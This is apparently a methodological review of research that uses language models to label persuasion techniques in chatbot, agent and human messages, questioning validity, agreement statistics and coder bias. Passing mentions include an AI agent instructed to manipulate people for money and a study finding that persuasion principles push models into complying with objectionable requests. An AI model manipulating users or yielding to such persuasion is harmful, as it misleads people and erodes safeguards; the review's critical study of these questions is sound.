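Some techniques were more common in the human comments than in the AI turns. Negative emotional appeals were 10.3 percentage points more frequent, and testimonials from non-experts were 7.8 points more frequent. Threats appeared only in the human comments. Compliments were about equally frequent in both.

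The techniques in the AI turns varied greatly by topic. In mental health conversations, 53.1% of AI turns contained Encouragement, and compliments and affirmation were also more common. Techniques also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 was 9.2 points above the average for Logical Appeal, and Qwen3 was 11.1 points above it for positive emotional appeals. The simulated user's response style had much less effect.

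Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that LLMs persuade mainly through logic and evidence, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure. They suggest this difference may help explain why users find chatbots convincing and impartial.

### Persuading or explaining

Logical Appeal was most common in the explainlikeimfive conversations, at 82.0% of AI turns, compared with 75.9% in the politics conversations. If the label measured attempts to persuade, we'd expect the reverse, because people post in explainlikeimfive to learn how something works. The label seems to mostly identify explanations.

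Gemini was following its codebook when it labelled plain explanations as persuasion. The codebook contains three worked examples, all about quitting smoking. The only one for Logical Appeal is an explanation of how nicotine patches and gum reduce cravings. It comes from a reply in which the chatbot begins by praising the question and promises to say why each method works. Another example labels the sentence "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" as Confirmation Bias, although it seems to be a correct answer to something the user asked. The instructions allow the coder to report no techniques, but none of the examples shows a turn without one.

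Evidence-based persuasion was 11.8 points more common in replies to simulated users who asked factual questions. A chatbot that gives facts when asked for them therefore scores as more persuasive than one that doesn't.

The second condition, with its instruction to persuade, offers a rough test of discriminant validity. In an equal mix of turns from the two conditions, a turn containing Logical Appeal, the most common technique, has a 53% probability of coming from the persuasive condition (77.4 divided by the sum of 77.4 and 68.9), barely above the 50% for a randomly drawn turn. The probability is 61% for Framing and 15% for Reflective Thinking, so some of the 40 categories do separate persuading from merely answering. The share of turns with at least one technique can't separate them, since it was already 99.96% without the instruction.

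Even the small rise in Logical Appeal is hard to interpret, because the persuasive prompt also included instructions to explain well. It described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and asked for clarity and coherence as well as persuasiveness.

Poungpeth and colleagues caution that identifying a technique in a message doesn't necessarily mean the message is persuasive. This caveat concerns the effect on the listener, not whether the chatbot was arguing for anything.

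A good defence of their reading is that persuasion doesn't require an intention to persuade. An explanation can change someone's mind more easily than an open argument, because the listener isn't on guard. If a chatbot answers the gluten question with a single cause and leaves out the rival explanations, the user will probably come away believing in that cause, whether or not the answer was meant to persuade. On this view the audit counts how often users meet material that could persuade them, which may well be nearly always. The labels also vary sensibly between topics, which they wouldn't do if the coder assigned them at random.

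Research on human arguments supports part of this defence. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. They had GPT-5.1 code each reply for logos, ethos and pathos, and their figures imply that about 97% of replies contained logos. People who are openly trying to persuade do rely on reasons, so it's fair to count reasoning as a persuasion technique. But by design, only half the replies in the sample had changed the poster's view, so a label that applies to about 97% of them is of very little use for identifying which ones worked.

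The defence therefore supports a claim about exposure, but not the stronger statement in the audit's abstract that LLMs "spontaneously persuade the user in virtually all conversations". That standard would also count a textbook's ordinary explanations as persuasion. A stricter codebook could reserve Logical Appeal for reasoning that supports a recommendation or a disputed claim. The share would then fall, and it would be interesting to see whether it fell more for AI turns than for human comments.

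### Two kappas for two kinds of text

Two expert annotators labelled 53 AI responses and 65 Reddit comments to provide a standard for choosing the LLM coder. Their kappa on the AI responses was 0.597 macro-averaged and 0.847 micro-averaged. On the Reddit comments, it was 0.906 and 0.912. Agreement may have been higher on the Reddit comments because techniques described for human persuaders are easier to recognise in human writing, but several other explanations also fit these figures.

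The first is that a few labels given by only one annotator can lower a macro average a lot when the sample is this small and the list of techniques this long. Suppose 30 techniques appear in the 53 AI responses. The annotators agree perfectly on 18 of them, and each of the other 12 has a single label that only one annotator gave. Kappa is 1 for each of the 18 and 0 for each of the 12, so the macro average is 0.60, although the annotators differ on just 12 of 1,590 decisions. The real annotators must have disagreed more often than that, because the micro figure in this example would be about 0.95, higher than the one reported, if each annotator gave roughly three labels per response.

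Length and practice may also have contributed. In a long answer, annotators have more passages to overlook, and two techniques can overlap in more places. The annotators also seem to have coded the Reddit comments second, after arguing over the definitions.

The biggest difficulty in comparing the two sets of kappas is that both were calculated after the annotators met to resolve disagreements in their independent coding. Resolving every disagreement would have produced a kappa of 1, so 0.597 presumably means that many remained. The 0.906 for the Reddit comments may mean only that the annotators discussed those more thoroughly. Poungpeth and colleagues give no kappas for the independent round, which would show whether the categories suit human text better.

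The comparison between the annotators and Gemini is more informative. Gemini's "accuracy@3" on the AI responses was 98.1%, which is apparently the share of responses in which at least one of its labels (three at most) matched the annotators' (52 of 53 is 98.1%). The annotators had therefore also found a technique in nearly every response, so the near-100% headline figure results from the definitions rather than from an error by Gemini.

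The shares for single techniques are less certain. Gemini's precision on the AI responses was 58.3%, even though a label counted as correct if either annotator had used it. About four in ten of its labels were therefore probably ones that neither annotator had given. The researchers had also tried 18 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting on the same texts and kept the best, which tends to make the chosen combination look more accurate than it is.

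### A model that coded its own answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the coder and one of the five audited models. The other two candidate coders, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were closely related to two other audited models, so none of the three was fully independent. This matters most for comparisons between models. Gemini's answers were coded as the least like the human comments, with unusually high rates of Reciprocity and Reflective Thinking. The difference may be real, or Gemini may code its own style differently from that of other models.

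Research on whether models favour their own writing is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest parallel to coding, because models gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. A program could check some of these criteria, such as whether a text contained commas. When a text failed a criterion, models could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. The size of the bias varied a lot. On a test of following instructions, it was statistically significant for only two of 12 models, while on a coding test GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overrate its own work as that of unrelated models.

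In a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe faults. That makes the direction of any bias in the audit hard to predict. Gemini might label pressure tactics too rarely in its own answers because they sound like faults, and label logic too often because it sounds like a virtue.

Other studies suggest that self-preference is smaller than it looks, or that it depends on whether the text's author is identified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements mixed bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers than its rival is right to prefer them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a common pool.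 Self-preference disappeared when the selecting model wasn't identified. Judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, even when the label was false. The audit's instructions to Gemini identified the text as an AI model's response but didn't name the model, so this kind of bias should have had little effect on the comparison between models.

The comparison between AI and human text may be more vulnerable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points more than their general tastes would predict, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But all five liked machine-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with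 36% for human judges.

A coder with this preference might recognize an argument in polished machine prose and miss the same argument in a rough comment, although liking a text is different from finding persuasion techniques in it. Gemini's accuracy@3 was 73.3% on the Reddit comments and 98.1% on the AI responses, so unequal errors could account for some of the difference between people and machines.

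To guard against circularity, Chen and colleagues chose a coder that wasn't one of the eight models they were testing, although its developer had also made two of the eight. Poungpeth and colleagues could check their results by having a model from an unrelated developer recode a few hundred turns without telling it who wrote them.

### Long answers and simulated users

Poungpeth and colleagues describe the AI responses as lengthy and often full of bullet points, yet they compare them one for one with Reddit comments. Suppose every sentence, human or AI, has a 28% chance of containing something the coder would label. A three-sentence comment then has a 63% chance of getting at least one label, and a 20-sentence answer has a 99.9% chance. With these invented lengths, the difference in length alone reproduces both headline figures.

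Text length can't explain all the differences, because people used more negative emotion and more personal testimony than the chatbots did, even though their texts were probably shorter. Those two differences are among the audit's more convincing results.

The limit of three labels per turn also means that a less prominent technique in a long answer can go unrecorded. Reflective Thinking may have fallen so sharply in the persuasive condition partly because Framing was labelled instead.

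The Reddit commenters also had a different task from the chatbots. One of the politics posts was a headline about demands that Jared Kushner resign over the government's pandemic response. The researchers rewrote it for the chatbots as a question about whether he had really abandoned a national testing plan. The commenters were reacting to the news in front of an audience whose votes decided which comments entered the sample, so it's no surprise that anger did well. Much also depends on the choice of forum. On ChangeMyView, for example, 97% of replies contained logos, although logos is a broader category than Logical Appeal.

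The use of simulated users limits how far the audit's results apply to real conversations, as Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge. It also weakens the finding that the user's style hardly matters, because the chatbot gives its first answer before the simulated user has replied in any style. If the 7,657 turns come from the 3,000 conversations without an instruction to persuade, about two in five are first answers. The turns also come from just 40 questions, ten per topic, so one unusual post could noticeably shift the results for its forum.

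A simulated user also can't show whether any of the techniques worked. Chen and colleagues asked eight models to play the original poster on ChangeMyView and judge whether a reply had changed their mind. The models' verdicts barely agreed with those of the real posters, with kappas between 0.079 and 0.178.

### The same list applied to sentences

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, applied the list to conversations with real people. Their 274 participants either played the part of an LLM in training or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three AI agents, which asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels. GPT-4o labelled the agents' 10,566 sentences by family of technique, with an added category for sentences with no strategy, such as greetings.

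No technique appeared in 52.1% of the charity agent's sentences, 47.9% of the money-seeking agent's and 31.3% of the hotel agent's. These agents were told to persuade, yet many of their sentences had no technique, while the audit's chatbots had no such instructions and used one in nearly every turn. The two results are compatible because the first counts sentences and the second counts turns. Counting sentences is more useful because the shares are far enough from 0% and 100% to move in either direction.

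The mix of techniques also differed between agents. The charity agent relied most on information (10.2% of sentences), credibility (8.9%), relationships (7.8%) and emotion (7.1%). The money-seeking agent made more use of biased information (9.4%), relationships (8.9%) and scarcity (6.4%). The hotel agent used biased information in 23.2% of sentences and scarcity in 15%.

The scarcity figures are decent evidence of validity. Fan and colleagues gave the promoted hotels few free rooms and told the agent that it could mention availability. The scarcity label appeared often in the hotel conversations, but on only 2 of the 5,078 sentences in the charity conversations. The deception figures are less encouraging. The money-seeking agent was told to manipulate people, but GPT-4o labelled only 35 of its 3,610 sentences as deceptive. Coders who see only the transcript often can't tell that a statement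 is false.

The labels were checked only lightly. One author reviewed 210 labels the coder had already assigned and judged 88% correct, well above the 47% a coder could get by marking every sentence as containing no strategy. The coder and the agents were all OpenAI models.

Because real people took part, Fan and colleagues could also compare persuasion with its results. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% on the money-seeking task when another model played the target. In the study's control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay, although the money was imaginary.

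## Cialdini's principles applied to AI agents in a simulated social network

For *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers at UCLA and Salesforce filled a small imitation of Twitter entirely with copies of a language model and told one or two of them to win the others over to a political position. Another model then labeled the persuaders' private plans and public posts with Cialdini's six original principles. Those principles describe how people respond to other people, so it is unclear what the labels mean when the speaker is a model, and even less clear when the listener is one too.

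### One persuader or two

Each run is about one policy statement, for example that the sale of new petrol cars should end by 2035. The researchers copied who follows whom from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts, without the names or tweets, and replaced each account with an agent. In half the runs, the most-followed agent is the only persuader. Its prompt says that it strongly believes the statement and has to convince the others. In the other half, a second persuader elsewhere in the network argues the opposite.

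The remaining agents are persuadees. Their prompts describe them as ordinary social media users and give each one an opinion. The closer a persuadee is to a persuader in the network, the more favourable its opinion is to that persuader. With a single persuader, these opinions range from neutral to strong agreement, so no persuadee starts out opposed.

A run has ten rounds. In each round, the persuaders act first, then the persuadees read a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies and can post, comment, repost, like, follow or do nothing. Finally, the researchers ask every persuadee how much it agrees with the statement, on a seven-point scale. They average the answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, with 0 for strong disagreement and 1 for strong agreement. A persuadee split evenly between "neutral" (0.5) and "lean to agree" (0.67) scores about 0.58. The paper calls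 this score a belief, but it is the answer of a character whose opinion the researchers wrote into the prompt, and the question comes with a reminder that compelling arguments can change beliefs.

The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), using the same model for every agent in a run. With one persuader, the scores mostly moved from the answer the model gives on its own towards the persuader's position, but with two persuaders they ended close to the model's own answer. Anyone coding only the transcripts would have missed most of this movement, because only 0.18% of the persuadees' messages announced a reversal and 12.4% softened a position.

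### Plans and posts

Each persuader first writes a plan for the round, and a second call to the model then produces the posts and comments. GPT-5 mini, the LLM coder, labelled the plans, posts and comments, and could assign as many of the six principles as it found.

Commitment was the most common label in the persuaders' posts, or close to it, for all four models. Reciprocity and scarcity were usually rare. The order of the other principles is less clear. The paper's main text ranks social proof second for the two GPT models, while an appendix lists their top two as commitment and liking. When GPT-4o had an opponent, its second most common label was authority, at 23.4% of all labels, compared with 35.5% for commitment.

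The topic affected which principles persuaders used more than the model or the presence of an opponent did. In the GPT runs, 81% of persuaders' posts on technology and AI policy appealed to authority, but only 7% did on cultural norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents. On those norms, 95% of posts got the liking label and 86% got commitment. This makes sense, since there are more experts to cite on AI licensing than on obedience to parents. Researchers can therefore make the same model appear to favor authority or liking just by choosing different topics.

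The commitment figures look too high, though. The principle requires an earlier statement or action to build on, yet the coder found it in about three-quarters of posts. A post to a whole network can't easily remind each reader of a promise, and the persuader's first post appears before any persuadee has written anything. Perhaps the coder also applied the label to sentences like "Let's commit to cleaner cities", which ask for a commitment without building on an earlier one.

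The plans contained more principles than the posts did. Only 72.7% of the labels on a plan also appeared on the text that followed. Social proof fell the most, from 84.8% in plans to 49.6% in posts, and commitment fell from 90.2% to 74.7%. Only reciprocity rose, from 14% to 16.5%. The researchers checked whether the persuaders had delivered the missing principles through likes, reposts and follows, and found almost no sign of it. They conclude that the plans overstate the rhetoric readers see.

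There are more mundane explanations. A plan can include a line such as "I'll mention how many people support this", which is easy to label as social proof, while a coder has to infer social proof from the wording of a post. A plan also covers a whole round, in which the persuader may write several posts and comments. If the researchers compared each message with the full plan, as they seem to have done, a principle that appears in one comment counts as missing from the others. The 72.7% is also hard to judge without a baseline. Since commitment appears in 74.7% of posts, a plan that includes commitment would have a 74.7% chance of "follow-through" even if it were paired with a random post.

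Whatever the explanation, researchers who want to count how often models use each principle should code the messages rather than the plans. In this study, coding the plans would have made the figure for social proof 35 points higher.

### Principles and success

The researchers also tested whether posts that used a given principle came more often from successful runs. For both GPT models, posts that used liking came from successful runs more often when there was one persuader, by 10 to 13 percentage points, and less often when there were two, by 3 to 7 points. GPT-4o's posts that used authority came from successful runs less often in one-sided runs, by 19 points, but there was no such link when there was an opponent. The researchers conclude only that the links depend on the setting.

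That caution seems right, because we can't determine from these figures what effect the principles had. Both the choice of principle and the persuadees' final opinions depend heavily on the topic. All the posts in a run share one outcome, so a test that treats each post as a separate observation will make the links between principles and opinions look more certain than they are. In the one-sided runs, seeing one more of the persuader's posts was associated with practically no change in a persuadee's score, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the wording of individual posts.

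### What 87.3% correct means

All these results depend on GPT-5 mini's labels. To check them, two annotators each read 50 posts. For every post, they saw GPT-5 mini's label for each of the six principles, with a definition and an example, and marked the label correct or incorrect. They marked 87.3% of the labels correct, ranging from 81% for liking to 91% for social proof. The rate was about the same for posts by GPT and Gemini models.

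The design is better than the one Munir and colleagues used for health videos, because the annotators also judged cases in which the coder had found nothing. They accepted 86.2% of the "present" verdicts and 88.2% of the "absent" ones. Together with the overall figure, these rates imply that about 45% of verdicts were "present" and that the coder found roughly 86% of the instances the annotators considered real. So the coder probably didn't mislabel posts on a large scale or miss most of the real instances.

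But the annotators saw the coder's answer before giving their own, so the coding wasn't blind. The researchers call the evaluation blind because it hid which model had written the post and which had labelled it. Schroeder and colleagues found that such suggestions sway annotators, so 87.3% is best read as an upper bound. The paper gives no agreement between the two annotators, and nobody checked the labels on the plans, which supply one side of the plan-to-text comparison.

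The 83% accuracy for reciprocity is weak evidence that the coder can detect it. If reciprocity appears in about 16.5% of posts, a coder that always answered "absent" would be right about 83.5% of the time.

Even perfect labels would show only that the words fit the definitions. For example, an annotator can correctly label "most of your neighbours have signed" as social proof without knowing whether the neighbours exist.

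### What each principle assumes about the speaker

Reciprocity works by making people feel indebted for a favour, which normally takes some sacrifice and which the giver could have withheld. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I've compared all 40 insurance policies for you, so please at least try my first choice." The user has benefited and may feel indebted, even though the comparison took seconds, the chatbot would have done it for anyone, and there is nobody to repay, except perhaps the company that runs the chatbot.

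Commitment depends much more on the listener, who wants to be consistent. A chatbot can say "You told me on Monday that you'd stop answering email after eight" as truthfully as a friend can, and it may have the exact words on record. But a friend could think less of you if you break your word. It's also unclear whether telling a chatbot makes a commitment public, which would strengthen it.

Social proof requires a speaker who knows what other people do. When a mortgage broker says, "Most people in your position choose the fixed rate", the claim may draw on years of clients. A model may have taken the same claim from a survey, which is nearly as good a basis. Or it may have produced the sentence because such sentences are common in sales talk, in which case the claim isn't based on anyone's actual choices but still gets the same label.

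Authority covers both citing an expert and posing as one. If a model correctly reports what a medical association recommends, the expertise belongs to the association and the speaker hardly matters. If it writes "In my years of treating bad backs, I've seen this exercise work", it claims expertise of its own, based on treating patients it never had. The model may still know more about back pain than many doctors, but people trust doctors partly because they can lose their reputation or licence for giving bad advice. A codebook could easily separate the two kinds of authority, and for AI transcripts it probably should.

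Liking often depends on similarity, but "I'm a nervous flyer too, and this airline always calms me down" can't be true of a chatbot. People learn something from a human compliment because the speaker might have thought otherwise or kept quiet. A chatbot trained to be pleasant may compliment nearly everyone, so its compliments may tell people less, even when they are accurate. A chatbot can still use warm wording and perhaps create a feeling of working together on a task.

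Most scarcity appeals are claims about the world that are true or false no matter who says them, such as "There are two seats left on the Friday train." The speaker matters only when the scarce thing is the speaker's own time. "I can only help you with this for the next ten minutes" makes sense from a busy lawyer, but from a chatbot it's usually false, unless the user is about to reach a usage limit.

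The simulation's labels did not include unity, Cialdini's seventh principle, which is the hardest to apply to AI agents. "We parents have to stick together" presupposes that the speaker is a parent. A model is not a parent, so when it writes this sentence, only the wording of the appeal remains, unless the listener responds to the claim of shared identity anyway.

### Does the speaker matter to a human listener?

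One view is that coders can apply Cialdini's principles despite these missing elements, because the principles describe listeners, and a listener can feel indebted to a machine that gave up nothing. On this view, "reciprocity" names a kind of message and the response it tends to produce in people, whatever the speaker is or intends.

The main support for this view comes from the Computers Are Social Actors research programme, which Clifford Nass and colleagues began in the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people applied social habits such as politeness and reciprocity to computers without thinking about it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested reciprocity on 76 people. A computer first helped each person with a web search, either well or poorly. The person could then help a computer by comparing colours.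 After good help, people completed an average of 11.0 comparisons for the same computer and 5.9 for a different but identical one. That gap is difficult to explain unless people felt they owed something to the computer that had helped them.

*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* gives more recent support. Participants estimated numbers of dots and then divided resources between other players. They gave more to players who had agreed with their estimates, and this favouritism was about as strong towards AI players as towards human ones.

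The opposing view is that a label implies a mechanism. When a coder writes "reciprocity", readers assume that a sense of debt explains why the message might work, but a listener who knows that nobody gave anything up may feel no debt. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested something close to this in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* by asking 899 people to make choices about sharing money with a partner. People shared 29.9% of the time with another person and about 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person. The rate fell to 13.4% if the machine kept its earnings and to 9.4% if nobody received them. Reciprocity was also much stronger when a human stood to gain. The machines all played the same way, so the differences between them came from participants' knowledge of who would benefit.

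Claims of group membership have a similar problem. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, saw a computer's ranking and then revised their own. Students followed the computer's suggestions more when told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, but not when told that they and the computer were both on the "blue team". This suggests that saying "we're on the same side" needs a real shared stake to be persuasive, although the researchers note that a bare team label might also have failed between people.

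Even the politeness result, one of the best-known findings of the programme, did not replicate on desktop computers. In the original experiment, 20 people rated a computer tutor more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did (5.6 against 4.5 out of 10). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, in which case the effect could fade for chatbots too. But the desktop computer never called itself "I", so the result is weak evidence about a system that chats fluently. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the early experiments mostly used single sessions with simple machines that kept no memory of the user. A chatbot that stores information about a user for months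 might provoke stronger social responses, or people might get used to it.

The listener's country can matter as well. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in two games that reward cooperation but tempt players to cheat. Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, while people in Japan treated both alike. A label that assumes the listener has a certain feeling towards the speaker may therefore fit the same transcript better in Japan than in the United States.

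Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. Between people, hedges, apologies and other softeners tended to come before replies that matched the speaker's style more closely. When ChatGPT used them, the replies matched less closely. I would not put much weight on this as evidence about persuasion, because matching someone's style isn't agreeing with them. The two collections also differ greatly, with ChatGPT's turns averaging 1,008 words and the equivalent human turns 63. Still, the result shows why researchers need to test whether a cue works the same way for human and AI speakers.

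This evidence supports using "reciprocity" as a label for a message that mentions a favour and asks for something in return. Showing that reciprocity made the user comply would require more evidence, ideally from an experiment in which some people think the message comes from a person and others know it comes from a model. Knowing that a model wrote the message might well eliminate the effect of unity but not that of commitment.

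### When the listener is a model as well

The argument that only the listener matters doesn't justify applying Cialdini's principles to the simulation, because the listeners there are also AI agents. A model that receives a favour may have no sense of obligation to return it.

Human writing is full of exchanges in which people return favours and defer to experts, and a model trained on it may have learned to continue them in the usual way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which rude prompts tended to make models perform worse, and suggests that models reproduce the human association between rudeness and failed cooperation. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which Cialdini co-authored, found that his principles affect models' compliance.

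If models respond because of learned patterns, "reciprocity" would describe behaviour that resembles human reciprocity but might break down under different conditions. For example, a person who learns that a favour took no effort may stop feeling indebted, while a model might comply just as often. A model might also stop complying after a change of wording that no person would notice.

Some principles also take on a different meaning inside the simulation. Commitment can work through the prompt that asks for a persuadee's opinion, because that prompt also lists the persuadee's recent actions and the model may simply answer in line with them. An agent gives up nothing by doing a favour, since it can like or repost without limit in a round. The persuader also resembles its audience more closely than a human salesperson could, because they are all the same model with different instructions.

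Social proof is useful evidence partly because other people have their own experience and may have looked into the matter separately. Thirty agents that run on one model and share its default opinions provide much less independent evidence than thirty people, however many of them like a post. A persuadee could still respond to the apparent consensus, but it would be a poor guide to whether the statement is right.

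The study doesn't show which principles the persuadees responded to. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages shared at least one principle with an earlier message from a persuader. This overlap isn't strong evidence of imitation, because many unrelated messages would also share a principle. In the human check, the persuaders' posts had nearly three labels each on average, and most posts were labeled as using commitment.

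A better test would change one thing at a time. The researchers did this for the position under debate by reversing the statement on four topics while keeping the network and the agents the same. Opinions then moved in the opposite direction in three of the four combinations of model and setting. Researchers could test a principle the same way, by removing the compliment or the claim about what most people think from a persuader's post, leaving the argument unchanged, and checking whether the persuadees' scores still move.

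## Charity appeals labelled by three language models

When a language model labels messages written by a chatbot, either one could cause an odd result. If people wrote the messages, the cause must be the coder or the codebook. One collection of human-written conversations has labels from both human and machine coders.

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 dialogues between paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each pair, a randomly chosen persuader tried to talk the listener into giving part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Afterwards, both people privately entered an amount to give, so the resulting PersuasionForGood corpus records what listeners did as well as what they said. Of the 236 listeners who agreed to donate in the dialogues that Wang and colleagues coded, 88 gave nothing. In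 the whole corpus, 545 listeners (54%) gave something.

The donation amounts are less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues report an average gift of $0.35 and say that nobody could give more than the task paid, but *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) found donations of up to $700 in the data. A single $700 entry adds about 69 cents to the average. Whether someone donated is therefore a better outcome to study than how much they gave.

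### The human labels

Four research assistants coded each sentence in 300 of the dialogues using ten persuasion strategies. Seven were appeals that used logic, emotion, credibility, a small first request (foot-in-the-door), the persuader's own promise to donate (self-modeling), a personal story, or information about how to donate. The other three were questions about whether the listener knew the charity, what they thought of it, and what experience they had of giving.

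The assistants drafted the codebook on ten dialogues and practised on five more until Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.70 for every category. They then divided the remaining dialogues among themselves, so most of the 300 have labels from only one person. They found 91 personal stories in the 300 dialogues, so five dialogues would contain one or two on average, too few for a meaningful alpha. The human labels are a useful reference, but their reliability is less certain than "above 0.70" suggests.

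Wang and colleagues also gave the persuaders tips on strategies, with example sentences. Some persuaders probably wrote their appeals with those examples in mind, which should make the appeals easier to recognise than those in ordinary conversation.

### Agreement at three levels of detail

Petrova and colleagues had three models label all 10,600 persuader turns: Qwen3:30b from Alibaba, Mistral-Small-3.2 from Mistral AI and Phi-4 from Microsoft. Their list of strategies draws on Cialdini and on Marwell and Schmitt. It has 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for conversation management, such as greetings. Each model received a turn with up to five earlier turns and assigned it a category, then one strategy within that category.

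| What has to match | Kappa between pairs of models | All three models match |
|---|---|---|
| The exact strategy | 0.38 to 0.54 | 34.1% of turns |
| The category | 0.44 to 0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| Persuasion or conversation management | 0.66 to 0.75 | not reported |

With 50 labels, two models rarely match by chance, so the kappas for exact strategies mean that they chose the same label for roughly 42% to 57% of turns. These figures include greetings and goodbyes, so agreement on persuasive turns alone is probably lower.

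Some of the disagreement concerns whole categories. Qwen assigned 7.3% of turns to Framing & Presentation, and Mistral less than 1%.

The list of strategies was also longer than necessary for these dialogues. Qwen never assigned five of the 41 strategies, including promises and punishments, which strangers on a task website have no means to carry out. Only 22 strategies appeared in at least 20 dialogues.

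To compare the models with the human coders, Petrova and colleagues reduced both sets of labels to three groups: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Kappa was 0.507 on 3,047 turns. The models agreed with one another more closely on the similar split between persuasion and conversation management, but some of the gap comes from differences between the codebooks. Wang and colleagues didn't count a plain request to donate as a strategy, because every dialogue contains one. Petrova and colleagues have a persuasive category called Call to Action, which covers 6% of turns. Unless they moved it to "everything else" for the comparison, many of those turns count as disagreements even if the models and the human coders all followed their rules. Another difference is that the human coders labelled sentences, while the models labelled turns.

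Models may also share a way of labelling persuasion that people don't. When Chen and colleagues had a second model recode their ChangeMyView replies for logos, ethos and pathos, the kappa between the two models was 0.817, compared with 0.660 between two people. Agreement between people and models can be low even with a short list of categories. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, sorted strategies in the PersuasionForGood corpus into logical, emotional and credibility appeals, and the kappa between GPT-4 and a human annotator was only 0.33.

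The expert who checked 100 machine labels confirmed 84 and mostly objected to choices between similar strategies, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. The sample covered every label the model had used, but with only about two turns per label, it was too small to show much about the accuracy of any one of them. Nobody has measured how well people would agree on the 41 strategies, so a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54 could reflect poor coders or a codebook that nobody could apply consistently.

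### The guilt result

Petrova and colleagues' clearest finding is that Guilt Induction was the only strategy significantly linked to lower donation rates. Their example of it is "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" In dialogues that Qwen labelled as using guilt, 32.7% of listeners donated, compared with 56.0% in the other dialogues. The other two models applied the label to far fewer dialogues, but the difference in donation rates was nearly the same.

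| | Qwen3 | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues labelled with guilt | 104 | 35 | 36 |
| Donation rate with guilt, compared with the rest | −23.3 points | −23.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Donation rate with reciprocity, compared with the rest | +20.1 points | +5.8 points | +10.4 points |

Only 16 dialogues were labelled as guilt by all three models. The published percentages imply that at least one model gave that label to 117, so all three agreed on about one in seven of these.

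The result replicates even though the models often disagree about which dialogues get the label, partly because they differ in strictness. Mistral and Phi-4 labelled 71 dialogues between them, counting shared ones twice, and the overlaps imply that Qwen also labelled 57 of those 71. The two stricter models therefore labelled mostly dialogues from Qwen's larger set. If donation rates are low throughout that set, any selection from it will show a similar gap. But differences in strictness can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mistral and Phi-4 were about equally strict and still shared only about 17 dialogues.

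Coders can also find the same gap without identifying guilt at all. Suppose 300 of the 1,017 conversations are going badly, and 31% of those end in a donation. Three coders each attach "guilt" to a random selection of the 300, labelling 104, 35 and 36 conversations respectively. All three would apply the label to the same conversation only once or twice, yet each would find a donation rate 23 to 25 percentage points lower in the conversations they labelled. The label would predict the outcome and the result would replicate across coders, but the label would be measuring whether a conversation is going badly.

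The models' labels overlap far more than they would by chance. Their shared result shows that the guilt label tracks something connected with not donating. In 63 dialogues, Qwen was the only model to label guilt, and only 30.2% of those listeners donated. If these labels were random mistakes, the rate would be a little over half. Petrova and colleagues conclude that even borderline guilt goes with fewer donations. That may be right, but if guilt itself put listeners off, one might expect the clearest cases to have the lowest donation rate. The 16 dialogues that all three models labelled as guilt had a slightly higher rate, 37.5%, but this comparison can't settle much because it rests on six donors among 16 listeners.

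The close match between the three gaps is also partly luck, since one extra donation would move Mistral's figure by about three points. All three analyses use the same conversations and donations, so they show that the finding holds when the coder changes, but they don't test whether it would replicate with new people.

A result is still more credible if it holds when a different model codes the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 annotation tasks and found that some choice of model and prompt could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the false hypotheses. The reciprocity row shows the problem on a small scale, since a researcher using Qwen would report a 20-point advantage and one using Mistral would report no significant effect.

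Results depend on the codebook as well as the coder. Petrova and colleagues illustrate reciprocity with a persuader who offers to match the listener's gift. Wang and colleagues' codebook uses "I will match your donation" as an example of self-modeling, which had practically no association with donating. The same offer therefore supports either a finding about reciprocity or a null result about self-modeling, depending on the codebook.

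### Guilt or resistance

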